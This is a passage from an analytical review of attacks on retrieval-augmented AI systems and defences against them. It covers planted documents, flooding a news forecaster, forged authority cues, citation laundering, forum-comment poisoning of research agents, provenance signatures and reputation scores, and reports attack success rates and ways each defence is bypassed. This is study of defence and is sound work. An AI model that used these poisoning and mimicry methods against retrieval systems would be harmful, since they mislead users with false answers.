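When five of the ten passages are planted, certified accuracy is zero. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method could do better from the passages alone, because even a person can't find the right answer unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. An honest passage that doesn't mention the waiver period takes up one of the ten places without supporting the right answer. The guarantee also applies only if at most k′ passages are planted, and it doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to stay within that limit. Xiang and colleagues consider a small k′ realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results.

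### Can ranking or geometry replace the honest majority?

Search engine companies have spent more than two decades fighting people who try to push their pages up the results. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses that work by treating a high rank as a sign of reliability.

Their system also answers from each document separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and gives only that set to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. In the example on Shen and colleagues' slides, the question is which smartphone sold best in the United States in 2023. Three higher-ranked documents name an iPhone and two lower-ranked ones name "fakePhone", so the system keeps the three.

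Rank only breaks ties in this version. If six of ten documents name the fake phone and don't contradict each other, they form the largest set, wherever they rank. With a perfect contradiction checker, the method will always keep exactly the honest documents as long as fewer than half of all the documents are planted, which is the same condition as before.

With an imperfect checker, the main theorem allows at most a fifth of the documents to be planted. It also requires the checker's rate of false contradictions between honest answers to be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. With eight honest documents the limit is about 6%, and it falls as m grows. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests measure something slightly different from this error rate, and short answers may be easier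 to compare, but it isn't obvious that the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

A second version, for large numbers of documents, samples small sets and picks reliable documents more often. An honest minority could in principle win if it ranked highly enough, so an attacker would need high rankings as well as many pages. This is the more promising approach, but it depends on the ranking being hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *ReliabilityRAG*, had declined to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Each position seems reasonable for some systems. A major search engine weighs a site's standing, while the retriever in a company assistant may only measure how closely a passage resembles the question, which an attacker can easily arrange.

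*RAGSentinel* tries to detect planted documents using the internal states of a separate language encoder. It records how each document shifts the encoder's state when added to the question, and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median of the remaining shifts, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of documents can't move this point very far. The filter discards documents too far from the median and passes on at most half of those retrieved.

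With one planted document in ten, this filter cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions from 38% to 3%, using Llama-3.1-8B. Attackers who knew the method but had no access to the encoder did only slightly better than those who didn't. Planting more documents helped attackers much more. Their success rate stayed below 14% with two planted documents, but with about four, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. The filter removes documents that are far from the majority, so once most documents are planted, it removes the honest ones. The paper warns against treating the method as a complete solution where honest documents might not be the majority.

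### Flooding a news forecaster

All these proofs take the number of planted documents as given. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, varied that number in a system that forecasts events from the news. Their 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a football club would win its league, came from prediction platforms and already had known outcomes. The system searched a corpus of 17.4 million news articles but could retrieve only those collected before each question's forecast date.

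The forecaster retrieves 20 articles, rates their relevance, summarises up to ten, and takes the median of five forecasts. The attacker can publish articles but can't see the searches or alter the system. Lu and Zhang counted a forecast as flipped if the planted articles moved it across 50% in the attacker's direction. They left out questions where the forecast was already on the attacker's side.

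When the attacker pushed towards "yes", one planted article flipped 56% of the forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Some forecasts would have flipped without slanted articles. Rerunning the same forecaster with a different random seed flipped 12%. Five neutral articles, which gave equal space to both sides, flipped 30% towards "yes", because these models tend to raise their forecasts whenever they read more coverage. The slant of the five planted articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. There was no neutral test with one article, so the 56% can't be adjusted in the same way.

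The flip rate measures how much control the attacker has over the forecasts, and a flipped forecast can be more accurate than the original. Only 15% of the questions turned out "yes", so pushing the forecaster towards "yes" raised its mean squared error from 0.250 to 0.451, while pushing it towards "no" lowered the error to 0.217.

Making the system more selective didn't protect it from the attack. Lu and Zhang tried a version that kept at most five articles, all highly relevant, and told the model to be wary of speculative reports. Its forecasts were better without an attack, but five planted articles flipped 77% of them. The relevance filter removed a larger share of the honest articles than of the planted ones, which addressed the question more directly. On average, about 3.7 of the five articles it kept were planted, compared with 4.1 of up to ten in the original system.

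They then tested three defences on the original forecaster.

| Defence | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Five articles from unknown publishers: 14% flipped | The same articles with listed publishers' names: 77% flipped |
| Isolate-then-aggregate | One article: 18% flipped | Five articles: 52% flipped |
| Filter for unusually predictable text | Five articles as first generated: all removed | Five articles generated with more varied wording: 67% flipped |

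The allow-list failed because it read the publisher's name from a label that the attacker could fill in. The isolation defence makes one forecast per article and one with no article, then takes the median. It failed because planted articles produced most of the forecasts. Lu and Zhang put the total at about seven forecasts, five of them from planted articles. The median of seven is the fourth in order, so an attacker who supplies four controls the result. With one planted article, the flip rate was close to the defence's own random variation of 12% to 13%.

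Without a defence, the first article caused most of the damage, and going from one article to five added 18 points to the flip rate. With isolation, where the system counts sources, the same step added 34 points, so the extra articles helped the attacker more.

The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow planted articles less often. Lu and Zhang also inserted the articles directly into the corpus, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for a crawler to find them and might need to publish more. But the vote-counting problem doesn't depend on model size, because if five of seven forecasts follow planted articles, the median does too.

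### An auditor that looks for corroboration

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. One model reads the documents and reduces them to short structured claims. An auditor compares the claims, a gate checks whether enough of them survive to answer the question, and a last model writes the answer from the surviving claims alone.

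The auditor gives each claim a risk score

R = I(1 − S).

A claim's influence, I, measures how much the answer changes if the auditor removes the claim. Its support, S, is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The score is high when a claim has high influence and little support. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65, certifies those at or below 0.45, and sets aside the rest as uncertain.

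In this example, ten pages about waivers each give either 48 or 24 hours, and every page has I = 0.9 to keep the sums simple. If one page is planted, none of the other nine agrees with it, so S = 0 and R = 0.9. Each honest page agrees with eight of the other nine, so R = 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. More planted pages change the scores as follows.

| Planted pages | Honest pages | R for 48 hours | R for 24 hours | What the auditor certifies |
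|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 24 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48 hours |

In a real system, the value of I would also fall as more pages repeated the same claim, because removing one of six matching claims changes little. The planted claims would then look even safer.

In the main test, which used 50 questions from each of five sets, the attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against this system, compared with 27.5% against an undefended system and 14.3% against RobustRAG. This system also refused to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. On the three sets where Yu and colleagues checked correctness, 78% to 86% of the answers it gave were right.

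The paper describes its main test as using one planted document per question. Elsewhere, it reports that an average of 151 planted documents were retrieved per 50 questions, or about three per question. Only 28% of those documents yielded any claim for the auditor to examine. Part of the low success rate therefore comes from the first model leaving planted claims out, and the contrast between one planted document and several is less clear than the headline result suggests.

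Yu and colleagues then tried three attacks on the auditor. The most effective planted several documents that supported each other, and it got 70.3% of the planted claims past the auditor and 63.3% through the whole system. A claim that passes these checks doesn't always become the answer. The paper estimates an attack success rate of 8% to 10% for this strategy by scaling other results rather than measuring it directly.

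Other experiments in the paper did measure the answers. With five CorruptRAG documents, which present the false claim as a correction, the attack succeeded on 62% of science questions without a defence and 60% with the auditor, so the auditor's protection had almost disappeared. In a new sample of about 100 science questions, the main attack succeeded on 65% without a defence and 47% with the auditor. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sample, which contained more planted documents that agreed with each other.

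They got much better results by asking the auditor whether each claim was plausible given what the model already knew. Attack success fell to 26% in the CorruptRAG test and 26.5% in the larger sample. The improvement came from the model's memory, which the attacker hadn't written. On a subject the model knows nothing about, the auditor would have to rely on counting agreement again.

### Finding the copies

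If five pages share one origin, the system should count them as one source. The tests in *PoisonedRAG* showed that removing duplicate text isn't enough, because a language model can word every copy differently.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), look for copying by checking whether sources share mistakes. Two accurate sports sites will agree on most facts even if neither has copied. If they also list the same wrong birthday for a player, one of them has probably copied.

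A shared wrong value can be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct one. Suppose each site gets 20% of its facts wrong, each fact has ten equally likely wrong values, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other site. Two independent sites give the same correct value with probability 0.8² = 0.64. If one copies, this rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, which is only 1.2 times as high. The probability that they share a wrong value is 0.2²/10 = 0.004 without copying and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.1608 with it, which is about 40 times as high.

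To use this, the system has to identify which values are wrong. The 2009 method estimates the true values, each source's accuracy and the copying between sources together, and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle. It works best when sources overlap on many facts. Thirty sites set up to push one false claim may have nothing else in common. If the attacker fills them with accurate but varied material, their overlap doesn't look like copying. If the method initially rates the false claim as more likely because so many pages repeat it, it may treat the correct value, 24 hours, as the error and the honest sites that share it as the copiers.

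A system can also try to count origins instead of pages, so that thirty articles citing the same press release count as one report of what it says. This also helps when there is no attacker, because honest news sites often repeat each other, and it defeats an attacker whose many pages all trace back to one source. A more careful attacker can give each page its own invented interview or measurements, so that the pages seem to have separate origins.

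The system could respond by treating all pages of unknown origin as one source. In the opening example, thirty such pages would then multiply the odds by only 3. An attacker would gain nothing by adding more of these pages, but the system would also discard real independent reports from people who have no way to prove who they are.

### Many identities, one author

Counting sources is therefore partly a matter of counting the people behind them. Computer scientists met this problem earlier in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files for each other. These networks keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the copies give no protection if one person runs all the machines. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present many of them, except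 under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

One way to test whether identities are separate is to make them all do demanding computation at the same time. Douceur showed that this limits how many identities an attacker can fake only in proportion to the attacker's resources. Someone with thirty times the computing power of the weakest participant the network admits can pass as thirty participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, since false identities can vouch for each other.

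A RAG system that counts websites is in a worse position, because it usually doesn't test the identities. One person can register thirty domain names and be counted as thirty sources. Requiring accounts, fees or a long history would make each identity harder to get, which would lower c in the formula above, but not to zero.

A central authority could go further by checking that each publisher is a separate person or organisation. Even then, one organisation could pay thirty real people to publish the same claim, and their agreement would still have a single cause.

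### Where honest coverage is thin

An attacker who wants a majority has to outnumber the honest sources that answer the question. There may be thousands of these for a famous fact, but only two for the side effects of a rare drug interaction or a setting in obscure software, where three planted pages are enough.

Planted pages can win a vote even when they are a minority of the retrieved passages. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages, of which three are planted and only two honest ones contain the answer. The planted pages are 30% of the total, but if the other five honest passages say nothing about the question, they win by three to two. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have too few useful passages for any robust answer, and they do not try to protect those. In their tests, the gains from retrieving more passages became smaller beyond about ten, because lower-ranked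 passages carried less relevant information.

A defence's settings can also become weaker when few sources cover a question. RobustRAG's keyword version normally drops keywords that appear in too few answers. To avoid dropping everything when answers are scarce, it lowers the threshold to a fifth of the number of answers. A keyword must appear in two answers to be kept when there are ten, but in only one when there are five or fewer. A single planted page can then get its keyword into the final step, where the model has to choose between it and the true one.

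The auditor in *Cordon-MAS* does worse on a subject with one honest page. In the waiver example, with I still at 0.9, no other page supports the honest one, so it scores 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. If the attacker adds three pages, each agrees with two of the other three, so each scores 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 and the auditor certifies them all.

A new subject has few sources at first, even if it later attracts plenty of coverage. An attacker who publishes in the first hours may face no competing sources, and some honest writers may later repeat the false claim because it is all they can find. A system that records dates could treat a jump from one page to thirty in a week as a reason for caution, but genuine news causes similar jumps, and a patient attacker can spread the thirty pages over a year.

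## Can the system tell an authoritative source from an imitation?

The league's rulebook can settle the waiver question no matter how many fan sites disagree with it. A system that trusts some publishers more than others doesn't need most sources to agree, but it has to identify which documents the trusted publishers wrote. In authority mimicry, an attacker tries to pass off a document as one of theirs.

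At least four different things can make a document seem authoritative, and a defence that copes with one may fail against another.

| What the attacker uses | On the waiver question | Defence it defeats | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official tone | A page numbers its paragraphs and reads like a rulebook | A model or filter that judges reliability from the writing | Checking who published the page |
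| Claimed publisher | The page's author field contains the league's name | An allow-list or reputation weight that reads the name from the document | A signature, or a copy from the league's own site |
| Citation to a trusted body | A blog reports that the league has confirmed 48 hours | A check that the claim has a reputable source | Opening the source and reading it |
| Trusted host | A comment on a well-known forum gives 48 hours | An allow-list of websites | Judging the comment by its author, not by the site |

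How well an allow-list protects the system depends on what the system checks against it. If it checks the name printed on the page, the attacker can simply type a listed name, which is how planted articles got past the list in Lu and Zhang's news forecaster. If it checks the address from which it fetched the page, the attacker has to publish at a listed address, which is hard on the league's site but easy on a forum.

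### Do models prefer official sources?

Many systems have no allow-list and leave the model to decide how much weight to give a source's name. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models from four families make that decision.

Each question was about an invented person, building, product or similar subject, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. The researchers showed a model two tables that differed in only one detail, such as a date of birth, and made it choose between the two values. They then attributed the tables to invented sources: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. They ran all 7,440 pairs in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

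Their measure, source preference, is the change in the model's choice when the labels appear:

SP = P(A | labels) − P(A | no labels),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the value in table A. Suppose a model is evenly split between 24 and 48 hours. If it moves to 60% for 24 hours once that table carries a government label and the other a username, SP is 10 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers next and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although an attacker can often inflate or invent these numbers.

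Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government source. When Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, every model favoured the social media value, and SP shifted by 34 points on average. The shift was still 30 points when both copies carried the same username, and so came from a single source. When one table carried two usernames, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government value. The shift was therefore mostly due to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of users behind it.

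An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, so that repeating a table would no longer change its answer. Let f_t be the original model, f_s the copy in training, U a prompt without repetition and R the same prompt with one table repeated. The training minimised

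L = 0.2 × KL(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U)) + 0.8 × KL(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R)),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The term with U preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the term with R penalises any change that repetition causes.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when a government source faced social media users, even though the training examples included neither type of source. When a government source faced a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source.

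That is a good result, but it comes from one small model reading tidy tables. The training also makes the model rely more on the source label. If an attacker can write the label, the model may keep following one page with a forged government name even when several legitimate pages contradict it.

Operators can't find out which sources a model favours just by asking it. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly opposed to the model's behaviour.

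### Why publisher names made little difference elsewhere

Publishers' names seem to have had little effect on Lu and Zhang's forecaster. Planted articles that got past the allow-list by using listed publishers' names flipped about as many forecasts as planted articles did when there was no list. The comparison is rough because the list also kept out honest articles from smaller publishers.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) provides a closer comparison, in which four models decided whether to accept claims in news reports. When three differently worded reports were labelled Reuters, AP and BBC News, Llama 3.2 accepted 34% of the claims and phi4 accepted 95%. Without those famous names, they accepted 34% and 97%. Two Gemini models accepted nearly everything either way. The famous names also didn't increase acceptance when the three reports were identical copies.

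Different set-ups probably explain much of the conflict with *Whose Facts Win?*. Schuster and colleagues made the label the only relevant difference between two equally plausible tables, so even a weak preference would show. The forecaster, by contrast, works from summaries of articles full of arguments about real events, and the summaries may omit the publisher's name.

The measures also differ in that SP registers any change in probability, even if a label only moves a forecast from 60% to 65% and doesn't flip it.

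Lu and Zhang's five planted articles also agreed with each other, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition overrides the source in this situation. So the results may be compatible if models give slightly more weight to official sources but repetition overrides that. Someone could test this by giving the forecaster one planted article and changing only the publisher's name.

### Planted documents with official endorsements

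An attacker can also write an endorsement into the text. AuthChain, an attack from *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), plants a single document per question. The document connects the parts of the question in a chain of apparent evidence and includes an institution's endorsement and a recent date.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of the three *PoisonedRAG* test sets and retrieved five passages per question. Averaged over six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, the attack succeeded on 78% to 87% of questions, depending on the test set. A single *PoisonedRAG*-style text succeeded on 45% to 60%.

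Those figures don't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the chain of evidence. An experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closer. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and replaced the right answer with a wrong one in genuine documents. They compared these documents with versions that had authority cues, and mixed in different proportions of correct documents. The table gives the attack's average success rate across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

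| Share of documents that are correct | False documents without cues | False documents with cues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 61% |
| 67% | 13% | 45% |
| 75% | 9% | 45% |

As the number of correct documents grew, the false ones lost most of their influence without cues but kept much more of it with them. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, the cues raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from under 3% to 46%.

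This is the best evidence here that authority cues work, though it doesn't show why. The cues included a recent date, and the added text was built around the question and the false answer. The model may have given the false answer because it seemed to come from the institution, because it looked like news, or because it was easier to pick out.

AuthChain also did fairly well against two defences that weigh evidence. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer, and AstuteRAG has it compare the documents with its own knowledge. AuthChain's average success rate fell to 39–46% with InstructRAG and 29–41% with AstuteRAG. The *PoisonedRAG* text succeeded only 8–16% of the time against AstuteRAG. Neither defence looked up the endorsement. For many real claims this would be simple, because an institution that announces a new finding usually publishes it on its own site.

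*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined false endorsements with CorruptRAG's method of presenting the truth as out of date. The planted document presents the correct answer as formerly true, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. These rates were higher than AuthChain's in the same set-up, sometimes by only a percentage point.

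The corpora were tiny, however. The Natural Questions corpus held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted documents, one for each question, so almost half of it was planted. The attack was least successful on the MS MARCO corpus, which had about 9,100 genuine passages.

The experiments also can't show how much the institutions contributed. Changing the number of institutions requested from 5 to 25 made little difference, and Lu and colleagues didn't test the attack without any. They state that the results don't establish that authority cues cause trust. They left testing defences to future work, so it is unknown how well the attack would work against a system that searched for the invented events.

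### When the answer cites the wrong document

Many systems put a citation after each statement so that users can check it. Someone who reads "48 hours" next to a link to the genuine rulebook may not open the link. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) studied an attack that exploits this and called it citation laundering. The planted document supplies the false answer, but the system cites a trusted document that doesn't support it.

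In each test, the model received two genuine documents and one that the attacker controlled. Making a model repeat a falsehood was much easier than controlling what it cited. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model used for the detailed analysis, the strongest attack without explicit instructions raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers both contained the false claim and cited the trusted document. Across six models, this laundering rate ranged from 0% to 64% on the same test set.

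Guo argues that vulnerability depends on how readily a model cites. One model that hardly cited anything was immune, but the other models did not consistently follow this pattern. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted document in 60% of its answers and Gemma-4-E4B in 36%. Under attack, Qwen3-8B had a laundering rate of 9% and Gemma-4-E4B had a rate of 64%.

A wrong answer next to a trusted citation may not have come mainly from the planted document. Guo tested this by deleting each document in turn and measuring how much the answer's probabilities changed. Of the 13 laundered answers, only 5 were influenced most by the planted document, while 7 were influenced most by the cited document. The laundering rate was 5% when counting only answers that the planted document influenced most.

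The obvious defence is to check whether the cited document supports the statement. Guo's checker rejected most laundered citations, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in answers produced without an attack. Many of its mistakes involved sentences that only named a source, so there was no fact to test. Guo considers this kind of check insufficient in any case, because it can't identify the document that caused the answer. That seems too harsh, since a more accurate checker would still warn the user that the 48-hour figure isn't in the rulebook.

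Guo's alternative uses the deletion test to check whether the cited document is the most influential one. If it isn't, the system removes the most influential document and answers again. This cut laundering from 13% to 7%, with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and required running the model about four times per question. On models whose ordinary citations often didn't match the most influential document, the defence either caught almost nothing or raised too many false alarms.

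Guo then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and quoted from the trusted document, so that this document really influenced the answer. Laundering rose from 13% to 21% before the defence acted and from 7% to 12% afterwards. The defence detected roughly the same share of laundered answers (43%, down from 46%), so the attacker gained mainly by producing more of them.

However, laundering stayed at 5% by the stricter count. In the extra cases, the planted document wasn't the main influence. Each rate also comes from 100 questions, so a difference of eight answers could be partly chance.

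### Strangers' text on trusted sites

An attacker who posts a forum comment doesn't need to forge a name or add a false citation, because the comment really is on the site, and the site may well be on the allow-list. This matters for deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source agents on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Sites that publish users' posts supplied 17% to 23% of the pages, and more than half of those came from Reddit. The same few pages kept turning up for differently worded questions on a topic. An attacker can therefore reach many people by commenting on one of those pages, without having to guess their questions.

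The researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the excerpt from one page, without posting anything online. That page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of the reports mentioned it.

Longer passages at the end of full discussion threads worked about as well, although they made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. Some topics were harder to attack. An invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports for which agents had retrieved its page, while an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%.

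All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so current commercial products may be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on those products without posting false material on the live web, but they examined which sources the products cited. Gemini Deep Research took 12% of its citations from sites with user posts, while OpenAI's equivalent took only 3 out of 748 from such sites.

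Blocking such sites stops this attack, with little measured loss of quality. When the researchers blocked eight of them for one agent, Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent didn't search for replacements. The average quality score from a grading model fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such a score mostly reflects how well the agent's model writes. The score would hardly change if a report on cancelling a subscription lost the advice of someone who had succeeded.

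Their block also covers only the listed sites, so it misses other sites where strangers can write, as well as hacked pages on ordinary sites. A perplexity filter was no substitute, because the planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so the filter would have removed the genuine posts first.

An operator could instead keep the comments and weigh each one as a claim from an unknown person. The system would then have to identify the author of each passage as well as the site, since the same forum may carry posts from both a company's official account and a stranger who has just registered.

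### What provenance can establish

A false publisher's name is the easiest kind of mimicry to stop. One way is to verify the domain. If the system fetches the rulebook from the league's own address over an encrypted connection, the site's certificate shows that the server is authorised to use that address. A lookalike address can have a valid certificate too, so the operator has to specify the right address in advance. The certificate can't verify a copy that somebody has uploaded elsewhere.

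A digital signature travels with the document. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If the league signed every item in a feed of rule changes, a system could accept the items from an intermediary it doesn't trust. The operator would still need a reliable record of which key belongs to the league.

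Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies this to government information services. Each document carries an attestation, a record that includes its hash, its source, the time and a signature. The system gives each source a trust value τ, from 1.0 for primary legal texts to 0.1 for unsigned material, and ranks documents by

score = similarity × τ^α,

where α sets how much trust matters. With α = 1, an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.9 to the question scores 0.09. An agency's publication with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust value of 0.8 scores 0.56. The attacker can no longer reach the top just by wording a page to match the question.

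Few publishers sign their documents today, so Patil also proposes weaker checks with lower limits on trust. Verifying the web address limits trust to 0.5, and recording a document's hash on arrival to detect later changes limits it to 0.6. Patil designed these levels but did not implement them.

Patil tested the system on 500 encyclopaedia passages with 63 attack documents. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time. The signature check alone stopped every attacker without a valid signature but had no effect on those with one. An insider succeeded 8% of the time, and an adaptive insider, who made subtle changes and planted supporting documents, succeeded 11% of the time.

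Adding the other layers brought both figures to zero. The main reason was a detector that flags a new document if it covers the same subject as an authoritative document already in the corpus but isn't close to identical to it. Insiders who edited an existing document in place still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

The zeros should be treated with some caution. Patil simulated the signatures, so the result for outsiders largely follows from the assumption that they can't forge one. The detector also needs a clean corpus to compare against, and attack success rose to 5.7% when 5% of the corpus was poisoned from the start. A genuine change to the waiver rule would also resemble the old rule without matching it, and a fixed set of encyclopaedia passages is a poor test of whether the detector would let such updates through.

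Patil also derives a limit for corpora in which only some documents have signatures. If a share p of them do and the attacker can't forge any, the limit on attack success is (1 − p) times its rate without the defence. When every document has a signature, this correctly gives zero for outsiders. For mixed corpora it looks too optimistic, because it assumes that attacks weaken in proportion to the unsigned share. A corpus could be 99% signed and still contain the five texts per question that *PoisonedRAG* used.

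It is safer to apply provenance in the software that selects and ranks documents than to describe it to the model, because models can react very differently to the same description. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* added a note explaining that three identical reports all came from one source. Llama 3.2 accepted about as many claims as before. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to zero, and it also rejected true claims.

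### When the trusted publisher is compromised

A document with verified provenance can still be false, and the provenance can also be wrong about who published it. An attacker could take over an employee's account, steal the signing key or buy a domain that a trusted publisher has let lapse. The planted document would then pass every provenance check, because those checks verify only that it came from the right account, key or address.

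Trust weights make this worse. In the formula above, with α = 1, a document signed with a stolen key for a primary source scores ten times as high as the same text without a signature. The attacker may then need only one document instead of dozens.

Provenance is still useful once somebody discovers that a signing key was stolen. The operator can find everything signed with that key since the theft, remove it and trace which answers relied on it. This depends on the publisher noticing the theft and cancelling the key, and on the system checking for cancelled keys. Signed dates alone aren't enough to separate good documents from bad ones, because a thief can backdate a document unless an independent party records the time.

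For high-stakes documents, an operator can require signatures from two people with separate keys, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge approval. Changes to existing documents need the same protection as new documents, or an insider can edit an existing one instead.

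## What if the attacker behaves honestly first?

Knowing who published a page isn't enough to tell whether it is true, so a system can also check how often that publisher has been right before. An attacker can exploit this by building credibility gradually, for example by running a hockey statistics blog that is accurate for two seasons and then falsely gives the waiver period as 48 hours.

The attacker doesn't have to forge anything. The blog's address is real and its earlier pages are accurate, so the blog passes a provenance check.

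### Turning a record into a score

Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to score people on their past behaviour, because their customers had to pay strangers. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) derived such a score from probability theory. Suppose each contribution from a source is good with the same unknown probability p, and every value of p is equally likely at the start. After r good contributions and s bad ones, the probability density of p is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, which is a beta distribution. The score is its mean:

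score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A new source starts with a score of 1/2. Its score rises to 19/20, or 0.95, after 18 good contributions and to 99/100, or 0.99, after 98. If the next contribution is false, the score only drops to 99/101, or about 0.98. The source would have to make ten false contributions in a row to bring its score down to 0.90.

The formula works well for a source whose behaviour doesn't change. As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the beta model assumes a fixed probability of success over time, and an attacker who starts out honest breaks that assumption on purpose.

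An attacker can also exploit the score without changing behaviour. If one in every 50 of a source's contributions is false, its score will stay at about 0.98 indefinitely. That score is correct as an average, but the attacker chooses which contributions are false and can save them for the questions that matter.

Jøsang and Ismail describe an early attempt to use a good reputation to commit fraud. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had gained partly by rating each other favourably and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through.

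The score also falls only after somebody notices the lie and reports it. In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller simulated attackers who use this delay to fit in extra bad actions. These attackers clearly did better than those in systems where news spread instantly. A false page about waivers could mislead readers for months before anyone reported it, and the blog would keep its score of 0.99 the whole time.

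### Forgetting, stakes and caps

Jøsang and Ismail offer two adjustments to the basic formula. The first gradually discounts old behaviour by multiplying the running totals r and s by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new contribution. With λ = 0.9, the whole past never counts for more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 contributions. The second weights each contribution by what was at stake, so that a source can't build a reputation on trivial contributions. An operator can also cap the score so that no source gets full trust.

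The table shows what each rule does to a source that makes 98 good contributions and then a false one that somebody notices. In the row on stakes, each good contribution is minor and counts as 0.1, while the false one is important and counts as 10.

| Rule | Score before the false item | Score after it | How an attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 0.99 | 0.98 | Plant false items rarely |
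| Forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Behave well for a while and start again |
| Weighting by stakes | 0.92 | 0.50 | Do honest work on important questions too |
| Cap at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Build several sources that reach the cap |

Forgetting makes a recent lie lower a source's score more, but it also makes the lie's effect fade. With λ = 0.9, the source's score is back above 0.90 after 16 more honest contributions. A newcomer also needs only 16 honest contributions to pass 0.90, so a long record loses most of its advantage over a short one.

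Weighting by stakes has the largest effect in this example, provided that the system can tell which contributions are important. This is harder for web pages than for sales, because a web page has no price to indicate what is at stake. Importance also depends on the reader. The waiver period is trivial to most readers but matters to someone betting on where a player will be next week.

A cap limits what a single source can do, but a source needs only eight good contributions to reach full trust at 0.90. If the system applies the cap after calculating the score, the cap also hides bad behaviour. The source in the table could publish ten false items before its capped score moved. It would be better to limit a source's weight in the final answer and keep the uncapped score to detect a decline.

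Harsher rules also hurt honest sources. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru describe a trade-off between resisting attackers who alternate good and bad behaviour and accepting newcomers or reformed sources. A system that never restores lost trust will shut out a good site that once made a mistake, and one that requires a long record will ignore a new site run by an expert.

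### Scoring sources by agreement

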